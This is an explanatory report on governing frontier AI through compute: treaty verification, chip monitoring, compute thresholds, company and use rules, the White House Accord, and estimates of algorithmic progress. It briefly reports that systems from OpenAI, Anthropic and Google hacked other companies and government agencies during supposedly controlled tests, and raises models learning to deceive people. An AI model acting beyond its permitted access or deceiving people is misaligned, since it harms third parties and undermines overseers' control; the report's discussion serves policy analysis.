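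He advises governments to keep the option open with measures that cost relatively little now. They would track existing chips, limit the spread of chipmaking equipment, and encourage small customers to rent from large data centres instead of buying chips. They would fund monitoring technology and begin exchanging information with rivals. He recommends starting before the danger is clear, because nobody knows how much proliferation would be too much. Even a government that doubts the extinction risk has some reason to follow this advice, since it would need much of the same equipment to slow AI development or require particular safety methods. The argument is weaker for a government that intends to rely on legal liability or company reports.

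### Why training is easier to restrain than use

A finished model runs on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. Barnett estimates that the parameters of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte. A cluster of sixteen H100s, the largest that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, so it could hold a model of that size. To control the use of a dangerous model, inspectors would have to find far smaller clusters and work out what each was doing.

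A developer that deleted every copy of the model would have no way to prove it to a rival, because ordinary training spreads copies of the parameters over many chips and repeatedly saves the unfinished model. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent developers from training such models. He includes models that can automate AI research, because just running them could produce methods that undermine the compute limits.

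The draft treaty depends heavily on this difference between training and use. It would let people keep running existing models, on the grounds that in August 2025 these did not obviously seem able to advance AI research very far by themselves. Models have improved greatly since then, and a treaty signed now would also leave the newer ones in use. Negotiators would have to reassess them, and if they found some dangerous, they would need to control use, which is much harder.

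### What monitoring could do, and how ready it is

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a wider range of agreements, many much milder than a halt. States might, for example, agree to test whether large models can help with weapons of mass destruction before releasing them widely. Whatever the rule, inspectors have to establish that the declared computing was what the owner said it was, and that there was no undeclared computing. A country that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever check was weaker, so excellent monitoring of known data centres does little good if others stay hidden.

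They describe six largely independent ways to check:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- intelligence agencies

The measures that rely on people could start fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical measures until much more research is done. They studied only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so their cautious optimism doesn't extend to a 16-chip limit.

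*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms as of April 2026. Those most relevant to a treaty are:

| Function | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspect sites in person | Usable now |
| Measure electricity use to find large clusters | Usable now, but can't by itself tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Register chips and record transfers | Near term |
| Confirm a chip's location by timing its replies to known servers | Near term in software; more secure versions need research |
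| Count the operations a chip performs | Needs research and development |
| Prove what work a chip did without revealing the code or data | Needs research and development |
| Disable a chip whose licence has expired | Needs research and development, and faces strong political objections |
| Make a chip refuse large training runs unless several governments approve | Speculative |

The functions that would help a treaty most tend to be the least mature. According to one estimate cited in the taxonomy, on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. The location check is closer to use, and US lawmakers also want it for catching smugglers.

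Trust is also a problem, because China would have reason to suspect monitoring features built into American companies' chips, and the United States would have similar doubts about Huawei's. Separate devices that both countries had examined might be easier to accept, and owners could attach some of them to existing chips. The taxonomy argues for a standard closer to nuclear inspection, under which the devices don't have to be impossible to defeat as long as tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find.

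An agreement reached in the next few years would therefore rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, power meters and intelligence. Scher and colleagues accept this and plan for inspectors to have continuous physical access at first. Better verification might be useful even without a treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could check how foreign buyers use their chips, and so sell to some customers it now refuses because of where they are.

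### What carries over from nuclear inspection

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The comparison with AI works best for production, because nuclear fuel and advanced chips both pass through a few specialised plants, where inspectors can record what leaves. Rival powers have accepted such checks before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile plants for 13 years, weighing large vehicles as they left and x-raying some of them.

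Data centres are harder to police than nuclear sites. A nuclear inspector mainly needs to know how much material there is and where it has gone, but an AI inspector also needs to know what the chips are computing, since the same chips can answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next. Switching off every suspicious cluster would also be expensive and unpopular, because so much of the chips' use is civilian.

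There could be many more sites, too. If just 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in clusters of 100, inspectors would have to find 2,000 clusters in addition to the large data centres.

Nuclear and chemical treaties offer little guidance for controlling finished AI models. Inspectors have verified the destruction of most of the 97 declared chemical weapons plants, but they have no equivalent procedure for a model, which is a file that anyone can copy. Numerical limits on weapons also stay meaningful for longer than limits on training compute. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and a 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful now as it was then, but training with 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model as methods improve.

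The treaties also differ in how much failure is acceptable. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and did the same. Many people still consider the treaty a success because it probably kept the number of nuclear states down. Scher and colleagues believe that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so by their own reasoning a similar record for an AI treaty would be a disaster. For more modest aims, such as slowing development or enforcing safety tests, an imperfect treaty could be worth having.

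### Military data centres

The most obvious political objection is that no great power would let a rival inspect its military computing. Barnett agrees that leaders are unlikely to accept this today. But he points out that Washington and Moscow allowed intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, and he thinks leaders might do so again if they saw the alternative as a race to catastrophe. However, checking the work of a military data centre might reveal secrets such as war plans, which inspectors learn little about when they count missiles.

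Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, though they worry that other countries could see this as unfair. Governments could also estimate a site's chip count from satellite images, electricity data and sales records, without going inside.

Whether such an estimate is enough depends on the size of the site. Under the draft treaty's assumptions about speed, 500 H100s would need more than six years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a treaty could probably leave a few such sites alone. A site with 10,000 could do it in about four months, so inspectors would need some evidence of what it was doing. One option is to connect the chips with slow cables, which would mostly limit the site to running finished models, as would the restricted chips that Sastry and colleagues discussed. This would work less well if developers learned to train models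 with less communication between chips.

The draft has a bigger gap in its rules for suspected secret sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a request from the Executive Council, up to 20 times a year. But the Council can make a request only by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, is stricter because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it. If China vetoed an inspection, the United States would have to rely on its own intelligence and then decide whether to impose sanctions, withdraw or use force. The veto might persuade the two countries to sign, but it weakens the checks on the countries that matter most.

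### A ban that does not depend on chips

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 23 September 2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems by what they can do rather than by a compute limit. The ban would cover AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so, and AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules.

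The summary gives no FLOP threshold and mentions hardware only indirectly, listing export controls among the ways to stop other countries from building superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, adds that the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements, but does not say how countries would verify them.

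Sanders had taken the opposite approach six months earlier, on 25 March, when he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), it would cover sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with high-performance servers or liquid cooling. Twenty megawatts can power roughly 15,000 H100s. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

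A ban based on capability addresses the danger more directly than one based on chips or buildings. Scher and colleagues would have preferred a capability-based ban, but they based theirs on compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Under the September bill, the new agency would monitor leading systems throughout their development, so it would need to know who was training them and where. Chip and data-centre records would be one of the few ways to find developers who did not come forward.

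## The case for regulating companies, models or uses instead

A government that counts chips learns how much computing someone could do, but not whether the resulting system can help design a pathogen, whether the developer tested it, or whether a bank is using it to turn down loan applicants. Critics of compute governance want rules that directly cover a system's capabilities, testing and uses. They argue that the danger comes from what AI systems do and how carefully people run them, and that the number of chips is only a rough indicator of either.

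Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts much of the case for controlling compute and thinks US export controls on China have worked reasonably well. He objects to using such controls at home, because they are meant to deny computing power to a rival, and it would make no sense for a country to deny it to its own economy.

To police domestic misuse through hardware, the government would have to know what the chips were computing. A monitor built into each chip could in principle provide that information, even for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use them. But Ball argues that such a monitor would be a government-ordered security flaw at best, and at worst a means of watching all AI computing on those chips. He points to the Chinese hackers who got into American phone networks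 partly through access that the law had required for police wiretaps. Users would also have a reason to move their work to unmonitored hardware.

This is a strong argument against monitors inside chips. It is much weaker against a chip registry or a duty on cloud companies to report very large customers, since neither involves inspecting the computation. Ball himself supports a similar domestic policy, in which the government would give data-centre builders easier permits in return for strict cybersecurity.

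### Rules on uses and harms

Many harmful uses of AI are already illegal. A prosecutor can charge someone who used a language model to commit fraud without knowing how many FLOP went into training the model. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, considers regulation of AI applications broadly feasible and already under way, but thinks limits on frontier development would be much harder to verify. Rules on use also cover systems that a compute rule would miss. For example, a program that ranks job applicants may treat people unfairly even if it needs very little computing.

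Rules meant to prevent harm from AI can apply much more widely than their sponsors intended. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs, banking, healthcare and other services. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a company that advertises a job on social media. Because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, the company might need to write an impact assessment before posting it. A sensible court could reject that reading, but the company would have to rely on that happening.

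If the law instead applies only after harm occurs, it may require too little of the developer. Ball imagines AI agents committing 10,000 frauds in a day. The police would have to pursue each case, while the developer, who could perhaps have blocked them all, might face no consequences. Some dangers also arise before anyone uses the product. If a model learned during training to deceive people, its customers probably couldn't tell.

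Liability gives developers a reason to act earlier, because a court can make them pay for harm they carelessly allowed. Ball calls it America's default way of governing frontier AI and likes that it responds to actual harms instead of imagined ones. But he notes that only about half the money awarded in American injury litigation reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and others struggling to find or afford insurance.

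Ball objects most to making developers pay for their customers' misuse. He thinks AI will become a basic service like the phone network, and a fraud victim can't sue the phone company for carrying the call. A further problem is that no developer could pay the damages from the largest disasters.

Ball instead proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customer misuse. This would appeal only to developers that fear such lawsuits, and certifiers might compete by being lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, but some risk seems unavoidable when companies can choose their own supervisor.

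### Rules on tested capabilities

Officials could also test what a model can do and impose duties only if it proves dangerous. They might check whether it can break into computer networks or give useful help with a biological weapon. Unlike a FLOP count, a good test could let them identify a small but dangerous biology model and exempt a large, harmless one.

The United States has been trying a version of this since summer 2026. President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security on 2 June, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). On 4 August, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies to discuss a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: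 White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

Secrecy may keep developers from training models to pass the tests, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how good the tests are. Smaller developers have complained about the secrecy. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents frontier releases on unspecified criteria, which, if true, makes the scheme less voluntary than it sounds.

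A capability test needs a model to test, so it can't stop a developer from building one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some dangerous traits to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also warn that if a company becomes subject to regulation when it discovers a dangerous trait, it has a reason not to look for one. They would apply the law to leading developers from the start and use it to gather evidence about which traits are dangerous.

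### Rules on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose *entity-based regulation*, in which a developer's legal duties depend on what kind of company it is, not on the features of a particular model. They think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug company. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drugmaker's later actions seldom make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous. With banks, regulators supervise the whole company, since bad management can make a sound financial product risky overnight.

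Some dangers they describe would not show up in a test of any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might use a model only inside the company, for example to trade on financial markets. Or it might own two models that could each look acceptable alone but be dangerous together, such as a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has such knowledge.

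Company rules also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers change their models constantly, so a law requiring a safety report for each new model would have to specify how large a change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have developers report at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies they find in the systems they are training, storing or running. Developers would also report major decisions between these regular reports.

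One proposal for regulating companies suggests, as an example, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It estimates that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. A company might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one.

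The choice of limit still matters. A developer could complete the $390 million training run in the earlier example and stay under the $1 billion limit, as long as it spent less than $610 million on everything else. Lawmakers could lower the limit, but the rule would then cover more companies whose work poses little danger.

A more serious weakness is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer. They would still supervise the leading companies, because new dangers are likely to appear at those companies first. They would also invest heavily in making infrastructure harder to attack.

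Entity-based regulation also depends on compute, more than its contrast with chip rules suggests. One trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider is how much a company spends on compute, which a regulator could check against cloud bills. More fundamentally, few companies would be covered because frontier development is expensive. If it became cheap, regulating companies would run into much the same problem as regulating chips.

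### Compute thresholds in law

Most existing rules for frontier developers combine the two approaches. They cover models trained with more than a set number of FLOP, called a *compute threshold*, and place duties on the developer without restricting who can buy or rent chips. According to CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, thresholds are attractive because training compute is measurable and tracks capability, and because a high threshold spares small developers.

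The best-known thresholds differ in both size and effect:

| Law | Threshold | What the developer must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training, security measures and safety test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents | In force |
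| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP, including later training of the same model | Publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework | In effect since January 2026 |

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) points out that the executive order called the models it covered "dual-use foundation models", while the EU's term is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The EU threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the European Commission can designate a model that does, even if it falls below the threshold.

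Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and offers it in both Europe and California. The EU presumption applies immediately, but California's SB 53 does not. If the developer later spends another 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP improving the model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and SB 53 applies as well. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have fallen below both thresholds.

California had earlier considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other catastrophes. Its final version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and at least $100 million of compute. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding because it used more computing on each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan say SB 1047 almost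 certainly would not have covered o1-mini.

Training compute is also hard to define. A developer may have to restart a failed run, or may use one model to write training data for another, and lawmakers have to decide whether to count that computation. A company close to the limit would prefer a definition that kept it below. States might choose different definitions, so that the same model was covered in one state and exempt in another.

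In an influential 2024 critique, Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, called compute thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and because developers can improve a model without much more training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four ways other researchers have identified to get around a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model it already has, or spend more compute when the model answers questions.

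Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, also from 2024. They agreed that training compute is an imperfect measure of risk and should not decide which safety measures a developer must take. They wanted regulators to use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Ansari, who also wrote *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reached a similar view two years later, calling thresholds a useful "pre-screen" but not enough by themselves.

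The filter argument deals well with harmless models above the threshold, but less well with dangerous models below it. If an examination finds no serious danger, the developer has lost some time and money, and the regulator can stop there. But nobody examines models below the threshold, and the Commission's power to designate dangerous ones helps only if someone first brings them to its attention.

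Regulators also have to change thresholds as training methods improve. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can amend its threshold through a delegated act, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The think tank wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities instead.

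SB 53 uses revenue as well as FLOP to determine which developers it covers, which brings it closer to entity-based regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that combining a model threshold with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step. But a law can cover the right companies and still require too little of them. According to ARI, no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks it creates. ARI also says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

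### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026, relies entirely on companies. Its six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The text is under 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It asks companies to set up internal controls against cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to keep their AI systems from hacking others unintentionally. An internal team and an outside auditor would check the controls, and a committee of each company's board would review their reports.

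Each company has since agreed to form its safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold their board reviews by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

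The Accord addresses problems that chip rules can't. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had admitted that their systems hacked other companies, and even government agencies, during supposedly controlled tests. Export controls could not have prevented this, because the American developers were entitled to use their chips. An auditor inside the company could check whether the test environment was secure, who was monitoring it and what happened to earlier warnings. The auditor could also examine unreleased models.

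It is unclear whether auditors will get that much access. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. The companies choose and pay their auditors, and Elon Musk, who signed the agreement for xAI, described the arrangement as the companies "grading each other's homework". The agreement also has no penalty for a bad result or for ignoring one.

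The Accord is not law, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that some of its steps repeat what the companies were already doing or had promised. According to the Accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. One way to do that would be to create a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that answers to a government agency and makes rules with legal force. American stockbrokers already have one. The legal publication Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering such a body for all frontier AI developers, though critics fear that the industry would control it.

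The Accord's commitments apply only to the companies that signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, the two largest cloud providers, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). No Chinese developer signed either. Export controls, by contrast, affect Huawei and DeepSeek without their consent, because the United States can regulate their suppliers. Unlike an agreement among six well-known companies, chip records can also reveal a large developer that nobody knew about.

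A wider agreement on testing would also be difficult. On 21 September, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory tests and independent reviews of the most advanced models. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France and Russia did not join them.

### How the levers compare

Chip and cloud rules are better at finding large projects and reaching foreign companies. Company rules are better at revealing carelessness inside a known developer, and use rules can address harm from systems of any size. A government could combine them, as in the proposal to check developers' reports against cloud providers' records. The table compares each type of rule as a government could realistically use it, which in several cases goes beyond current law.

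| Lever | What it lets officials observe | Whom it binds | Does it work across borders? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Sales, shipments and declared buyers | Chip sellers directly, foreign buyers indirectly | Yes, while foreign buyers depend on controlled technology | Smuggling, hidden owners, rival chips |
| Cloud-provider duties | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Providers, and customers through them | Partly, if providers abroad need controlled chips | Split jobs, false declarations, providers outside the rules |
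| International compute limits | Registered chips, data centres and some of their activity | Member states and developers within them | Yes, among members that allow inspection | Secret sites, blocked inspections, withdrawal |
| Compute thresholds | Training compute that developers declare | Developers of models above the limit | Partly, if foreign developers want access to the market | Dangerous models below the limit, outdated numbers |
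| Entity-based rules | Security, internal use, staff and unreleased models | Large developers | Weakly, unless the company operates in the country | Weak auditors, industry influence, dangerous smaller firms |
| Capability tests | What a model does under test | Developers that must submit models, or choose to | Only if other countries require or accept the tests | Missed abilities, tests that come too late, reluctance to look |
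| Use rules and liability | Particular uses and harms that come to light | Users, businesses and sometimes developers | Weakly, because courts struggle to reach foreign offenders | Irreversible harm, untraceable offenders, excessive paperwork |

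## Does capability still depend on large amounts of compute?

Chip controls, cloud-provider duties and compute thresholds all rest on the assumption that building a powerful AI system takes a great many chips. This assumption combines two claims. The first is that the developer or country with the most chips will have the best models. The second is that only developers with enough compute can reach a fixed level of capability, such as being able to give useful help with a biological weapon. Denying chips to China depends mainly on the first claim. Safety regulation depends on the second as well, because a model that can help design a pathogen stays dangerous after someone builds a better one.

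### How quickly the requirement falls

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Researchers call this *algorithmic progress*, although some of it comes from better training data. If a capability needs *g* times less compute each year, the time until a developer with a smaller budget can reach it is

t = log(C / B) / log(g)

where C is the compute the capability needs now and B is the smaller budget. Suppose the capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP and the developer can afford 10²⁵. If *g* is 3, the developer has to wait about 2.1 years. If *g* is 60, the wait is about seven months.

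Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the value of 3 in a 2024 paper that used models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training. Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, estimated the value of 60 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included *post-training*, which is everything developers do to improve a model after pre-training.

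For each level on a capability index, Scher took the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level, and the median slope was 16×. The 60× figure is an average that gives more weight to the levels Scher thought most informative, so the choice of average alone makes almost a fourfold difference. Scher forecast a 20× fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

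*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has the same difficulty. Its main statistical model gives 6× a year, a simpler regression gives 20×, and direct observation of individual models gives about 10×, with results from 2× to 400×.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also by Ho, explains why the numbers are so unstable. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so each trend line may be based on only a few models. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that rate of improvement would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Some statistical models also assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. And if developers train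 their models to do well on the benchmarks, the estimates will be too high.

Ho's best guess is now 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Gundlach's lower estimate, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is about 1.6× a year, but it holds data and model size fixed and so leaves out much of what developers have improved.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the figure comes from | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
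|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× | Ho's later guess | 1 year | 2 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 13 months |

If the compute needed for a given capability fell a hundredfold, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 10²⁴, where the draft treaty's ban begins. Without the treaty's restrictions on research, that fall would take only about four years, even at the estimated rate of 3× a year.

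Scher's figures describe *catch-up* progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to match a leading developer's past results falls. This is the right measure for a regulator worried about a fixed level of danger. The figures are much less informative about how fast the leaders can advance without more chips.

### What better methods do for large clusters

Leading developers can use better methods too. Suppose one developer trains with 10²⁷ FLOP and another with 10²⁵, and both adopt a technique that makes training ten times as efficient. Their results now match what the old methods would have produced with 10²⁸ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The smaller developer has reached a level that used to be out of its range, but the larger one still has a hundredfold advantage in compute. Algorithmic progress can therefore let models below a fixed compute threshold reach the capabilities the threshold was meant to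 cover, without changing which developer leads.

Some techniques widen the gap between large and small training runs because they work better at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each input uses only part of the model. The design might make a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. The larger run would start with 100,000 times as much compute and end up with the equivalent of about 364,000 times as much.

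*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested this by training small models with old and new designs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. When the researchers extended these trends to the much larger training runs of 2023, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for close to 90% of the efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other innovations they tested made little difference at any scale.

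The 2026 version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that algorithmic progress for small models has been much slower than researchers had assumed. If this is right, much of the measured progress happened because developers were buying more chips, and people with small clusters have gained far less. That would strengthen the case for compute governance, but the evidence is thin. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10²³ FLOP, which is 100,000 times as much compute. Davidson also thinks the effect is small inside AI companies, which probably measure their progress every few months instead of comparing methods many years apart.

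In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a typical public model design and a public dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient and the newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9× a year. That is well below most of the estimates in the table, although the experiment left out post-training.

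Their result is awkward for regulators in one respect, because anyone can download a well-filtered public dataset. Careful filtering seems to help small models most, so public data probably helps developers who are behind the leaders. By contrast, Patel and Han think new model designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into the available memory. If they are right, research on model design has mostly helped developers with large clusters.

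### Capability gained after pre-training

Developers can improve a model without a larger pre-training run by giving it more reinforcement learning, or by letting it use more compute on each answer to reason at length or make many attempts. Recent data from OpenAI suggest that these methods produced most of the company's progress for nearly three years.

The data are measurements of *pretraining loss*, which shows how badly a model predicts unseen text before any post-training. If the model gave probability pᵢ to each correct next token (a word or part of a word), its loss over n tokens is

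L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

so a lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's results for models going back to GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the later model was far more capable.

GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its own index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

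However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no speed-up on WeirdML, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The authors suggest that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to separate the effects of pre-training from those of later improvements in open-weight models. Among models with the same pre-training loss, newer ones scored higher, and scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). So if a government stopped all improvement in pre-training, perhaps half the progress would continue. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading closed models.

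Capability gains from reinforcement learning and long reasoning are a serious problem for rules that count only pre-training compute. They are less of a problem for controls on chips, since both methods use chips. Barnett notes that if making a model dangerous through these methods takes a great deal of computing, only large clusters could do it, and regulators might already be monitoring those.

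The compute needed to run a model depends on whether someone wants one good answer or millions. A model performs roughly two operations per token for every parameter it uses. If it uses 100 billion parameters and makes 10,000 attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, it performs about 2 × 10²⁰ operations (FLOP). Sixteen H100s running at a tenth of their top speed could finish that in about a day and a half. A company would need about 2,300 H100s running at the same speed to give a million customers 100,000 tokens each every day. A limit on chips would therefore constrain the company much more than a small group with one dangerous question.

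### Copying and downloading

A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called *distillation*. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. A Chinese company that can't buy enough chips to develop a capability itself might still learn it from an American model over the internet, without importing any chips. To stop this, the American developer would have to distinguish the company's activity from that of ordinary customers.

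Distillation works much better for catching up than for taking the lead. Ho notes that if the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can produce a similar model with less compute, but it doesn't let anyone use 10²⁵ FLOP to surpass the best teacher model. Distillation may be only part of the reason followers catch up quickly. Ho thinks DeepSeek probably relied on it to some extent when it came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, but cites researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that Chinese progress has other sources too.

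Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs no training compute. A capability first reached by closed models therefore becomes available this way roughly when open models catch up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the lag since January 2026 at about four months, or 8 points on its capability index, slightly wider than in October 2025. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so four months is also a rough guide to how far China's public models trail the frontier. However, this comparison covers only released models, and American developers have stronger ones they have not released.

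Chip shortages alone would probably produce a longer delay. Suppose the open developers trained with a tenth as much compute as the leaders. To catch up in four months, they would need to improve 1,000-fold a year (10 to the power of 12/4). Even if their compute quadrupled every year, better methods would have to supply the other 250×, which is far above any central estimate in the table. So either their training runs are much more than a tenth the size of the leaders', or they get much of their capability by copying, or both. A country with few chips can still put a large share of them into one training run, though this leaves fewer for everything else.

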